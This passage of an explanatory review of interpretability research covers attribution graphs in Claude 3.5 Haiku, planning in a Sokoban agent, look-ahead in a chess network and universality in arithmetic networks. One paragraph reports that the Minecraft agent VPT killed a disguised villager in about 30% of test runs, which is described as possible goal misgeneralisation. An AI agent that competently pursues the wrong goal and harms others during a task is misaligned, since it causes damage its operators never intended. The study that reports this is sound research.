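Steps 3 and 4 are needed because the replacement is a rough copy. The largest version for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts, though the test was fairly demanding because it used only prompts where the original predicted the right token with less than 80% probability. After step 4 the outputs match exactly, but only because the error terms add back whatever the replacement misses, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

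To illustrate step 5 with invented numbers, suppose a feature that promotes the word "rabbit" receives input from three sources. An earlier feature with activation 2 and weight 0.5 contributes 1.0, another with activation 1 and weight 0.3 contributes 0.3, and an error term contributes 0.4. The total is 1.7, and the feature becomes active if this exceeds its threshold. In the graph, the first feature accounts for 59% of the input and the second for 18%. The remaining 24% comes from the error term, which nobody can interpret.

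### A planned rhyme

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and studied how it produced a next line ending in "rabbit". They expected the model to combine features for rhyme and meaning only when it reached the last word.

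In the graph, features that respond to the sound of "it" activated features for the candidate words "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. These candidate features then fed into features that promoted "rabbit" at the end of that line. A separate graph for the word "like", in the middle of the line, traced back to the same "rabbit" features, which appeared to steer the sentence towards a phrase that could end with "rabbit".

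Interventions in the original model supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that ended naturally in "habit". Steering towards another word worked at the line break but not at other tokens. The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" while the model completed a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases.

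This is good evidence that the features at the line break influence the rhyme, since changing them changed what the original model wrote. It doesn't show that the model always plans its rhymes. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the others, either the transcoder lacked the relevant features or the model had not planned ahead, and the researchers could not tell which from the graphs.

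### What the simplifications hide

Attention heads have to move the information about "rabbit" from the line break to the end of the next line. Because a graph holds the attention patterns fixed, it can show that a head moved this information but not why the head drew from the line break.

That gap is tolerable in the rhyme example, but in other cases most of the computation is in choosing which tokens to draw information from. *Circuit Tracing* gives the example of a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph attributes the answer "B" to features on the tokens around that option and leaves out how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Further experiments found crucial "correct answer" features, but the rest of the mechanism remained largely conjecture. The interventions used to check a graph usually hold attention fixed too, so they can't reveal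 what the graph left out.

Fixing the rescaling factors also means that strengthening one feature in the graph can't change the scale of everything else in the stream, as it can in the original model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues suspect that this is why their graphs predict the direction of an intervention's effects more accurately than the magnitude. One layer after an intervention, the graph's predictions were reasonably close to the original model's response, but the discrepancies grew over later layers.

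The error terms stand for computation that the transcoder failed to capture. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the reconstruction error averaged 21.7%, but it can be much higher on unusual text. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused, but error terms made up almost all of the graph on the disguised words, so nobody could trace the refusal back to those words. The method is therefore likely to be weakest on the unusual inputs that people checking an agent for safety most want to understand.

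Pruning makes the graphs readable by dropping many small effects, but those effects may still decide the output together. A completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features that remain in the graph. One graph for an invented acronym had 236 nodes and a score of 0.87. The default pruning setting cut it to 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and a stricter setting cut it to 27 nodes and 0.58. Researchers then simplify the graphs further by grouping related features by hand.

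The graph also omits inactive features, even when they help explain an output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question, and familiar names suppress them. If the model wrongly treats a name as familiar and invents an answer, part of the explanation is that they were inactive when they should have been active. The researchers found these features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about a made-up Michael Batkin, using the kind of matched pair that the method otherwise avoids.

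Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". The estimate covers prompts they chose themselves for one model, and they say the rate is hard to quantify precisely. They add that their published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Why the graphs do not add up

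Combining many graphs would not show how the whole model works, because a connection can change from prompt to prompt even though the model's weights don't. In the invented example, suppose the connection's weight is 0.5 because a head takes half of its mixture from the line break. If the head takes only a tenth on another prompt, the connection's weight falls to 0.1 and the contribution falls from 1.0 to 0.2. Adding or averaging the two graphs would not reveal the rule that sets the proportion.

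The features in the graphs also change between prompts. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found a broadly similar mechanism each time. Of the 27 features in the parts shared across languages, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. They also wrote 12 prompts that the model completed with "during" and found no feature active on all 12.

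Some parts of a traced computation do appear in other contexts. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 also fires in astronomical tables and academic citations. In one citation, it helps the model calculate a journal's publication year from its volume number. This suggests that the model reuses a piece of arithmetic in very different settings, but how it detects that each setting calls for addition remains unexplained.

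The other route to a global account is to ignore individual prompts and read the connections from the weights. For two features s and t, let u_s be the sum of everything s writes to the stream before t reads it, and let e_t be the direction in which t reads. Their direct connection has the *global weight*

V_{st} = u_s · e_t,

which is the same on every input. It omits all connections that pass through attention heads.

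Many of the largest global weights seem to be meaningless. Millions of features share the residual stream, so their directions overlap, and two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. *Circuit Tracing* calls these *interference weights*. They have no effect when the model processes the text the researchers examined, but they make it hard to find the connections that do.

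One remedy is to multiply the weight V_{st} by the ratio of the average of a_s a_t to the average of a_t. If features are either on (1) or off (0), this ratio is the share of t's active tokens on which s is also active. A weight of 5 then becomes 0 if s and t are never active together, and a weight of 0.4 becomes 0.2 if s is active on half of the tokens where t is.

The corrected connections are easier to interpret, but the correction removes some real ones. If s prevents t from becoming active, the two may never be active together, and the correction then sets their real connection to 0. The correction also makes the account depend on the text used to compute the averages, although the account is supposed to be global. An agent in a new kind of situation may activate two features that never occurred together in that text. Their interference weight would then affect what the agent does, even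 though the correction set it to 0.

Global weights have worked best where researchers can list every relevant input. When researchers studied the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, they kept only the features active on at least 10 sums, and most of the remaining connections made sense. They still misunderstood some features until they saw how each one responded to every sum. No comparable list exists for the situations a general-purpose agent may face.

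### Removing some of the simplifications

Explaining attention would remove the most serious omission. A head sets its attention pattern by giving each earlier position a score. If the stream at the current position is close to Σ f_i d_i, and the stream at an earlier position is close to Σ g_j h_j, then apart from rescaling the score is approximately

Σ_i Σ_j f_i g_j (d_i · M h_j),

where f_i and g_j are feature strengths, d_i and h_j are directions, and M is a matrix fixed by the head's weights. Each term gives the contribution of one pair of features, such as "the question asks for a year" at the current position and "correct answer" at the earlier one.

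The number of feature pairs makes this difficult. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has an average of 235 active features per token, which gives about 55,000 pairs for one head and two positions. The head then converts its scores into proportions that add up to 1, so the proportion for one position also depends on the scores of all the others. Several heads may also work together on a single operation. *Circuit Tracing* predicted that dictionaries trained on attention layers, or readable replacements for those layers, would make the problem more manageable.

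Using the model's own neurons as nodes would remove the transcoder and its error terms. Arora and colleagues found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse as SAE features, which makes this option more attractive than it looked in early 2025. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues had earlier compared cross-layer transcoders with neurons whose weak activations they had removed, and the transcoders did better on every measure they used. Dropping the transcoder may therefore mean larger graphs or parts that are harder to interpret.

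Other methods don't need to average over a whole task. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Wu and Barez that adapts edge attribution patching to individual prompts, including ordinary user questions without a fixed template. A related technique by Haklay and colleagues (2025) traces connections between different token positions, whereas earlier versions often treated a component as a single unit across the whole prompt. Both methods make circuits more specific, but neither shows how far a circuit applies beyond the examples used to find it.

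Open tools have made it easier to investigate such questions independently. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two Anthropic Fellows, built a circuit-tracing library that Anthropic released as open source. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) describes how the library connects to Neuronpedia, a website where people can explore the graphs. Outsiders can use the library to trace and alter features in models that already have trained transcoders. It removes much of the programming work, but its graphs still contain error terms.

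Long outputs remain a problem even with better tools. Lindsey and colleagues needed separate graphs for "rabbit" and "like", and connected them through their own interpretation and further experiments. If each token needed its own graph, tracing an agent that writes 500 tokens before it acts would require 500 graphs. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

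## Agents that have been worked out in small game worlds

The agents researchers have come closest to explaining as a whole are networks that play simple games. Such a network only plays its game, so an explanation of how it plays covers nearly everything it does. It also picks each move after a short computation, without first writing hundreds of tokens. The best-studied one plays the puzzle game Sokoban, and researchers have read much of its planning method directly from its weights.

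### A box-pushing puzzle

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled room until every box stands on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes, four targets and an 8-by-8 playing area. The player sees the whole board, and nothing happens by chance.

The agent is a *DRC* network, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The version researchers have studied most has three layers of 32 *channels*. Each channel is a grid of activations with one value for every square of the board, and it carries information from one move to the next. *Kernels* link the channels. Each kernel is a 3-by-3 block of weights that the network applies identically at every square. The network runs all three layers three times before each move, and each run is a *tick*. A final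 block then turns the result into a move.

DRC agents learn by *model-free* reinforcement learning, which means they receive rewards for good play but have no built-in model of the game in which to try out moves beforehand. Agents that plan usually have such a model. Guez and colleagues nevertheless found that a DRC agent played better with extra time to compute, as a planner would. The network had learned either to plan or to follow a large set of rules of thumb that looked like planning from outside.

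### Reading a plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a DRC agent. They say an agent plans if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by those sequences when it acts.

The researchers trained probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each answer could be up, down, left, right or never. The researchers didn't have to label the data by hand, because they could let the agent finish a level and record what it did. Each probe received only the 32 activations at one square in one layer. These probes did far better than probes given the board directly, which suggests that the network had already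 computed much of what the agent was going to do.

The answers for all the squares together formed a map of arrows that mostly led from boxes to targets. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, giving it 15 extra ticks, the map matched its later moves increasingly well. In one level, the map first showed a short route that would have blocked a corridor, then a few ticks later a longer route that worked.

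To test causation, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long route. When the choice was about the agent's own path, the agent solved the level by the long route in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer changed, compared with about 30% for random directions of similar size. When the choice was about a box, the success rates were 56%, 73% and 81% in the three layers, compared with 4–32% for random directions.

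This is strong evidence that a model-free agent can learn to plan, especially since the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the point in training when the probes began to work. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a different kind of network that plays Sokoban, and in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan.

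In an earlier study of another DRC agent, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a plan that predicted the agent's moves about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that the agent often walked in circles at the start of a level. Circling gave it extra computation steps before it had to commit to a course of action, and training encouraged this behavior.

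Probes can locate a plan without explaining how the network produces it. Bush and colleagues thought the network searched forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, but they inferred this from how the arrows spread.

### Channels that hold paths

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read a DRC agent's plan without probes. They inspected all 96 of the agent's channels by hand and found that many each record one kind of future move. For example, a box-right channel is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box right.

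They also tested the labels. At 10,000 moments in play, they changed a group's activations to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take:

| Channel group | Channels | Success of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Future box pushes | 20 | 86.3% |
| Future agent moves | 10 | 53.2% |
| Several directions combined | 29 | not listed |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 | 98.9% |
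| Next action, copied across the board | 4 | 99.7% |
| Positions of targets, boxes or agent | 8 | not listed |
| No label found | 21 | not listed |

The score for agent moves is low partly because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was pushing one. Changes based on probes worked less well, at 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes had also picked up channels that merely tend to be active at the same time as the plan.

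The first three groups in the table, 59 channels in all, are the *path channels*. These channels hold the plan, so the kernels between them should show how the network builds it. One set of kernels responds to boxes and targets and marks the squares next to them. A second set extends a path. Where a channel marks a push down, for example, an extension kernel adds the same mark one square below. Other extension kernels grow a path backward from the target. Kernels for turning corners have smaller weights, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue straight.

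Walls and targets add negative activation, which stops a path from growing through them. If a path has run into a wall, the extension kernels carry the negative activation back along it and erase its last few squares, which leaves room for another route. When two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. A separate group of long-term channels is not suppressed in this way. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, one of these channels can store the later push until the agent has made the earlier one.

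### One level, tick by tick

An example room has five columns, A to E from left to right, and five rows, 1 to 5 from top to bottom. The only box is at B2, and the target is at E5. The agent can push the box down three times and then right three times, or right first and then down. For simplicity, every mark has strength 1 and paths grow by one square per tick.

1. Tick 1: the network marks B2 for a push down and also for a push right. Working from the target, it marks D5 for a push right and E4 for a push down, since either push would put the box on E5.
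2. Tick 2: the forward kernels add "down" at B3 and "right" at C2. The backward kernels add "right" at C5 and "down" at E3.
3. Tick 3: the forward kernels add "down" at B4 and "right" at D2, and the backward kernels add "right" at B5 and "down" at E2. Both routes are now complete. Negative activation from the walls keeps "down" from spreading to B5 and "right" from spreading to E2.
4. Ticks 4 to 8: the two directions at B2 compete. Suppose that on each tick "down" becomes 1.5 times its old strength minus half the strength of "right", that "right" becomes 1.4 times its old strength minus half the strength of "down", and that neither can leave the range from 0 to 1. "Down" then stays at 1, while "right" falls to 0.90, 0.76, 0.56, 0.29 and finally 0.
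5. After tick 8: the rest of the losing route fades. Another kernel copies the push at B2 to B1, the square where the agent must stand to make it. The agent channels find a way to B1, and the next-action channels pick out the first move.

The room and the numbers are invented, but Taufeeque and colleagues traced a level with the same choice between two equally good routes. In the real network these processes overlap. Both routes were visible by the second tick, the box's direction was clear by the sixth, and the kernels kept extending the plan until the eighth. "Down" won there too, because its channels reinforce themselves slightly more strongly than those for "right". When the researchers deleted the kernels between the two directions in a similar level, both routes stayed active.

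The agent moves after every third tick, so it had already made one move before it decided which way to push the box. It therefore makes sense for the agent to walk in circles at the start of a harder level, while it is still deciding what to do.

### How well the account holds up

If the path channels hold the plan, erasing their memory should hurt the agent's performance much more than erasing the memory of other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues reset the 59 path channels before each move, so the agent had to recompute their contents from the current board. The share of medium-difficulty levels it solved dropped by 57.6%. Resetting the other 37 channels lowered the share by 10.5%, while resetting the same number of path channels, chosen at random, lowered it by 41.3%.

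They tested the backtracking mechanism in a level where a path ran into a wall. When they changed the negative activation at the wall to a positive value, the network drew a route through the wall. They repeated this at moments from 512 levels where a mark had suddenly faded next to a negative one. The change kept the mark from fading in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels, but only 48.9% for the short-term ones, where negative activation also has other uses.

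The account also led to a prediction that the agent's usual play would not suggest. The agent normally takes short routes, and training had penalised it for every step, but nothing in the kernels measures route length. Short routes should win only because they connect first. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network chose the long one. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one.

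The researchers could also repair a failure. The original network could solve a zigzag level of up to 15 by 15 squares, but on larger ones the marks faded before the path was complete. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let the network solve versions up to 25 by 25, though larger multipliers sometimes trapped the plan in a loop. The training levels were only 10 by 10, including the outer walls, so the repair is good evidence that the researchers had understood how paths grow.

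Other parts of the network remain unclear. Twenty-one of the 96 channels have no label, although they seem to matter little. The researchers also simplified the equations by treating the cell state, part of the network's memory, as roughly constant. Replacing it with its average at the start of each step reduced performance by 21%, so the simplified equations leave out something the agent uses. The pictures of extension kernels are averages, which many individual kernels resemble but most don't match exactly.

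Some of the agent's choices are also unexplained. It sometimes saves steps by pushing one box part of the way, moving another and then coming back to the first. Taufeeque and colleagues can't say how or when it decides to switch. Moving an obstacle or the agent by a single square can also change which plan the agent follows, with no apparent benefit.

The main analysis covers one trained network. The researchers found similar channels and extension kernels in four others trained from different random weights, and most of these also showed the same pattern of competition between directions. All five networks had the same design and played the same game, so these results don't show whether the method works on other kinds of agents.

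### Editing a goal in a maze

The Sokoban work followed a simpler experiment on an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) identified channels that track the position of the cheese. They then replaced the activations in those channels with activations from a maze with the cheese in a different place, and watched where the agent went.

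They could only partly redirect the agent this way. When they copied activations from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, the agent usually headed for the top right instead, where the cheese had been in the past. The cheese channels were therefore only one influence on its route.

This experiment was possible because locations in the maze match locations in the network's channels, and because the experimenters always know where the cheese is. It showed where the network represents a goal, but not how it finds a route there. The Sokoban researchers later used the same match between board and channels to study route-finding.

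### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, a much larger test, is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed the search and studied the network that proposes moves. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 small. It chooses a move in one forward pass and still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

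Leela treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so the researchers could examine what it stores at a particular square. They expected information about a future move to be stored at the square where the piece would land. They started with 900,000 chess puzzles with a known best line of play and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. In each puzzle, they looked for signs of the move the player would make after the opponent's reply.

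They made a small change to each position that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. Then they patched activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. At layer 10, patching the landing square of that later move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the 61 squares without a special role lowered them by only 0.55, or from 50% to about 37%.

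One attention head often carried information from the later move's landing square to the immediate move's landing square. Setting the single attention value between those squares to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the later move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

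This was convincing evidence of look-ahead, but only in positions the researchers had selected because look-ahead was likely there. Jenner and colleagues didn't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position or describe the algorithm precisely. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the evidence to moves up to seven ahead and found signs that Leela considers several lines of play. How it does so depends heavily on the position.

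### Explaining the planning and explaining the moves

Leela may play a different move even when it looks ahead correctly. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used the *logit lens*, which shows what move the network would choose if its remaining layers added nothing. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but no longer did by the final layer. Using selection rules close to those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved.

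The researchers repeated the earlier look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results, though with somewhat smaller effects, so look-ahead was working on these puzzles too. But the late layers favoured safe play. The correct moves were mostly checks and captures, often as part of a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases Leela replaced them with quiet moves. When the researchers steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led it to solve 519 that it had previously missed and miss 129 that it had previously solved.

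Anyone who knew only that Leela looks ahead would have predicted that it would play the right move in all 8,648 positions, but it played a wrong move in every one. A correct explanation of a planning mechanism can thus fail to explain what the agent does, because other parts of the network also affect its behavior. Sandmann and colleagues found evidence of what overrides the look-ahead, but not of how the network implements the override.

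The Sokoban account comes closer to covering both. Unlike a graph traced on one prompt, it describes weights, which are the same on every level. The predictions about long routes and large boards suggest that this advantage is real. But the tests measure how well parts of the mechanism are understood, not how often the account alone would predict the agent's next move.

Nobody could check such predictions on every board. Four boxes and an agent can be arranged in about 38 million ways in an empty 8-by-8 room, even before counting the possible placements of inner walls and targets. The agent's move also depends on what its channels have kept from earlier steps. The Sokoban work gives a fairly global account of how one family of networks plans in one game, but it doesn't provide an E that meets the worst-case standard for moves, because a shift of one square can change the plan for reasons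 the account doesn't cover.

### What Minecraft takes away

The successful studies shared several advantages. The network's activations matched places on a board, and the researchers knew the complete state of the game and could get labels for their probes from later play or a known solution. The network made each decision in one forward pass or a few ticks. Computer scientists had also long studied planning in such games, so the researchers had a good idea of what to look for.

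*VPT*, an agent that plays Minecraft, offers almost none of this. It has 250 million parameters. Its developers trained it on 70,000 hours of video of people playing and then with rewards for progress towards a diamond pickaxe. Like a human player, it sees the game as a stream of images and acts through the keyboard and mouse. It obtains the pickaxe in about 2% of runs. Successful runs take 3 to 10 minutes, or 3,600 to 12,000 frames, but VPT's memory covers only the last 128 frames, about six seconds.

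*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) examined how VPT keeps track of such a long task. Its attention heads mostly drew from the last few frames and from occasional key frames, such as one in which a block had just broken. The researchers suggested that VPT uses the key frames to identify which stage it has reached, though they called this speculative. In Sokoban, they could have compared such a guess with the agent's later moves at every square, but Minecraft provides no similar label for what a frame means to the network.

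The researchers learned more from changing the game world than from looking inside the network. Knowing that vision models often rely on superficial cues, they placed a villager in brown clothes under some leaves and logs and kept him there with invisible barriers. In roughly 30% of runs, VPT punched the villager to death, apparently because it mistook him for a tree trunk.

Jucys and colleagues describe this as *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation. VPT may instead have been seeking only wood and mistaken the villager for a tree. Telling these apart would require knowing how VPT recognises a tree and how that leads to an attack, and the study did not trace either. This matters even for a simple safeguard. When the researchers blocked attacks unless VPT was at least 99% certain, it left the villager alone but later got stuck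 trying to dig through grass.

Causal tests inside the network were less informative. On a recorded run of 300 frames, the researchers switched off each of 8,192 attention outputs in turn, at every frame. Switching off a single output had much effect only when VPT was undecided about whether to attack. The method was therefore least useful for explaining VPT's confident decision to punch the villager, which most needed explaining.

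Randomness also makes an intervention's effect harder to see, because VPT samples its actions and can behave differently from the same starting point. The researchers placed one villager on each side of the agent and ran the scene about 100 times. The agent went left about half the time and right about half the time, but in a few runs it ignored both villagers, and once it turned around and walked away. The researchers estimated that testing one ablation properly would take hundreds or thousands of runs, each using about 15 minutes of processor time. A thousand runs would take 250 hours, and repeating this for all 64 attention heads would take 16,000 hours. They instead compared action probabilities on recorded frames, which measures how an ablation changes the next action but not where the agent would have gone afterwards.

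## Why a method made for one agent may not work on another

Researchers could read the Sokoban agent's plan channel by channel because its channels matched the board. They had no similar match to use for VPT, which plays Minecraft. If every new kind of agent needs its own method, progress in explaining whole agents will be slow. But a narrow method may be enough if different networks learn the same mechanisms, because findings from a network that is easy to study will also hold in one that is harder to study.

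### How methods depend on their subjects

Some methods, including those used on Sokoban and the cheese maze, rely on the layout of the input to match activations to places. A robot's camera doesn't provide this match, because a cup moves across the image whenever the camera turns. On a web page, the same button may appear at a different point in the text each time the page loads.

Probes also need labels. In Sokoban, the labels came from the agent's later moves, and a robot simulator can provide them from its record of where every object is. Nobody has a comparable record of what a coding agent currently treats as the cause of a bug.

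Patching needs contrasting inputs, which researchers usually build by hand. Jucys and colleagues mention a study of how GPT-2 compares numbers, which used prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Changing the first date gives a matched prompt. For an agent, a researcher has to recreate the environment and the actions that led to the behaviour, and chance may still change the outcome. When Jucys and colleagues gave VPT enough logs at the start of an episode to make a crafting table, it picked them up, dropped them and went looking for trees. This happened again only after more than 500 further episodes.

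Reverse-engineering a network is also easier when researchers have a good guess about its algorithm. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) say in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* that efforts to reverse-engineer toy networks have succeeded largely because each network learned a distinct circuit that reflected the true structure of its task. Mathematicians had already worked out that structure. No textbook gives the algorithm for repairing unfamiliar software, so researchers studying a coding agent have much less idea what to look for.

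Four common methods differ in what they need, and agents differ in how easily they supply it:

| Method | What it needs | Board game | Robot | Web agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A label for each recorded activation | Yes, from the rules or later play | Mostly in simulation | For page contents, rarely for goals | For files and test results, rarely for plans |
| Activation patching | Two runs that differ in one known respect and line up position by position | Yes, by moving a piece | Difficult outside simulation | On saved pages, rarely on live ones | On short tasks, until the runs diverge |
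| SAE | Many recorded activations and a way to name the features | Yes, but naming takes knowledge of the game | Yes, but features for movement are hard to name | Yes, because most of the input is text | Yes, because most of the input is text |
| Channel-level analysis | Activations arranged like the environment | Yes, if the network keeps the board's layout | Rarely | No | No |

### Would similar networks learn the same mechanisms?

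These limits would be less serious if universality held, the claim that analogous features and circuits form in different models. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two versions of the claim. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Under weak universality, models share underlying principles, but each implements them through somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

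If the strong version is true, researchers could learn how a small agent works and then look for the same parts in a large one. But Barez and colleagues warn that even a complete understanding of one model may not carry over to others if only the weak version is true. Small networks trained on arithmetic are good for testing which version is true, because researchers can list every input and know exactly what the network should compute.

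### Two ways to add on a clock face

Nine hours after 8 o'clock, it is 5 o'clock. In *modular addition*, 8 + 9 therefore equals 5 modulo 12. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a small transformer had learned to add in this way by combining angles, a procedure now called the *clock* algorithm:

1. Place each number on a circle, 30 degrees apart. The number 8 is at 240 degrees and 9 is at 270 degrees. Their coordinates (cosine, sine) are (−0.5, −0.87) and (0, −1).
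2. Add the angles by multiplying coordinates. The new cosine is (−0.5)(0) − (−0.87)(−1) = −0.87, and the new sine is (−0.87)(0) + (−0.5)(−1) = 0.5. This point is at 150 degrees, where 5 is.
3. Give each candidate answer c the score cos(30° × (8 + 9 − c)). The score is 1 for 5, 0.87 for its neighbours 4 and 6, and −1 for 11, on the opposite side.

Step 2 multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input. An attention head can do this because it multiplies what it copies by attention proportions that also depend on the input. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that networks trained with constant attention proportions used a different procedure, called the *pizza* algorithm.

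The pizza algorithm averages the two points. For 8 and 9, the midpoint is (−0.25, −0.93), at 255 degrees. Every pair that adds up to 5 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 3 lies on the other half of the line, at 75 degrees. To find the answer, the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices contains it. It can do this with absolute values, which a feed-forward layer computes easily.

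This procedure works less well the farther apart the two numbers are on the circle. Its score for each candidate is the clock's score multiplied by |cos(15° × (a − b))|, where a and b are the two numbers. The multiplier is 0.97 for 8 and 9, but 0 for 2 and 8, which are opposite each other. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, so the procedure can't distinguish the two sums even though their answers differ. The networks Zhong and colleagues trained worked modulo 59 and used several circles with different spacings, so numbers nearly opposite on one circle were closer together on another. One pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when the researchers left it only one circle and 91.4% when they left it three.

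For that network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from each circle, while the clock formula explained about 75%. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with intermediate amounts of learned attention and found a sharp transition from pizza to clock as the amount increased. Wider networks needed more attention to switch. Both kinds of network got every sum right, so nobody could have told them apart by their accuracy.

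Many networks did neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was 6% to 12% for transformers with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left those networks for later study.

### How different are the clock and the pizza?

These results seem to rule out strong universality even for a task as simple as addition. But later studies argue that the two algorithms are more alike than they appear.

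*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both as versions of one strategy, based on the *Chinese remainder theorem*, which lets us split a sum into smaller ones. To find 8 + 9 modulo 12, we can work out that the answer leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4. The only number from 0 to 11 that leaves both remainders is 5.

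Exact splitting is impossible modulo 59 because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use an approximate version, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer to numbers close together on one circle, and combining several circles identifies the right one. They proved that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the trained networks followed that pattern. They compare the strategy to a standard search algorithm that programmers can write in several ways. On this view, the clock and the pizza are still different circuits, but they follow the same general plan.

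Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the clock arises naturally. They analysed groups of neurons, including some from trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the supposed clock network and the pizza network, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the inputs to a group of first-layer neurons. Plotted in those dimensions, the inputs filled a disc, as midpoints do, whereas the clock algorithm would have put them on the rim. Across hundreds of trained networks, the two kinds of attention gave nearly identical results.

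A more recent result suggests the opposite. Zhong and colleagues had measured how little the score for the correct answer depends on the distance between the two numbers, and got 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network. On the same measure, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports values between 0.976 and 0.990 for its networks, whatever their random starting weights and learning rule, so they clearly resemble the clock network. The two findings may be compatible, because this measure uses the final scores, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues based their case mainly on the first layer. A network could have a disc in its first layer and still produce clock-like final scores.

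Whether two networks "use the same algorithm" therefore depends on the level of description and the part of the network under study. The low-level differences matter for reusing a method, because an intervention that changes the products in step 2 of the clock will not work on a network that takes averages, even if both networks fit the same abstract strategy.

### Three explanations of one multiplication table

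The dispute over group operations concerns networks with the same design and task. In its main example, a network with one hidden layer receives two ways of shuffling five objects and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. There are 120 shuffles and so 14,400 pairs. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes the task as completing a multiplication table, and in that study the network trains on a random 40% of the entries.

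According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network represents each shuffle as a matrix and multiplies the two matrices. It then scores each candidate answer by how close the objects would come to their starting order if someone applied both shuffles and then undid the candidate. For one of the two families of matrices their main network used, this score is the number of objects back in their original places minus one, and it reaches its maximum of 4 only for the correct answer. The two families together explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's outputs. But networks trained from different random weights used different families and learned them in different orders. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

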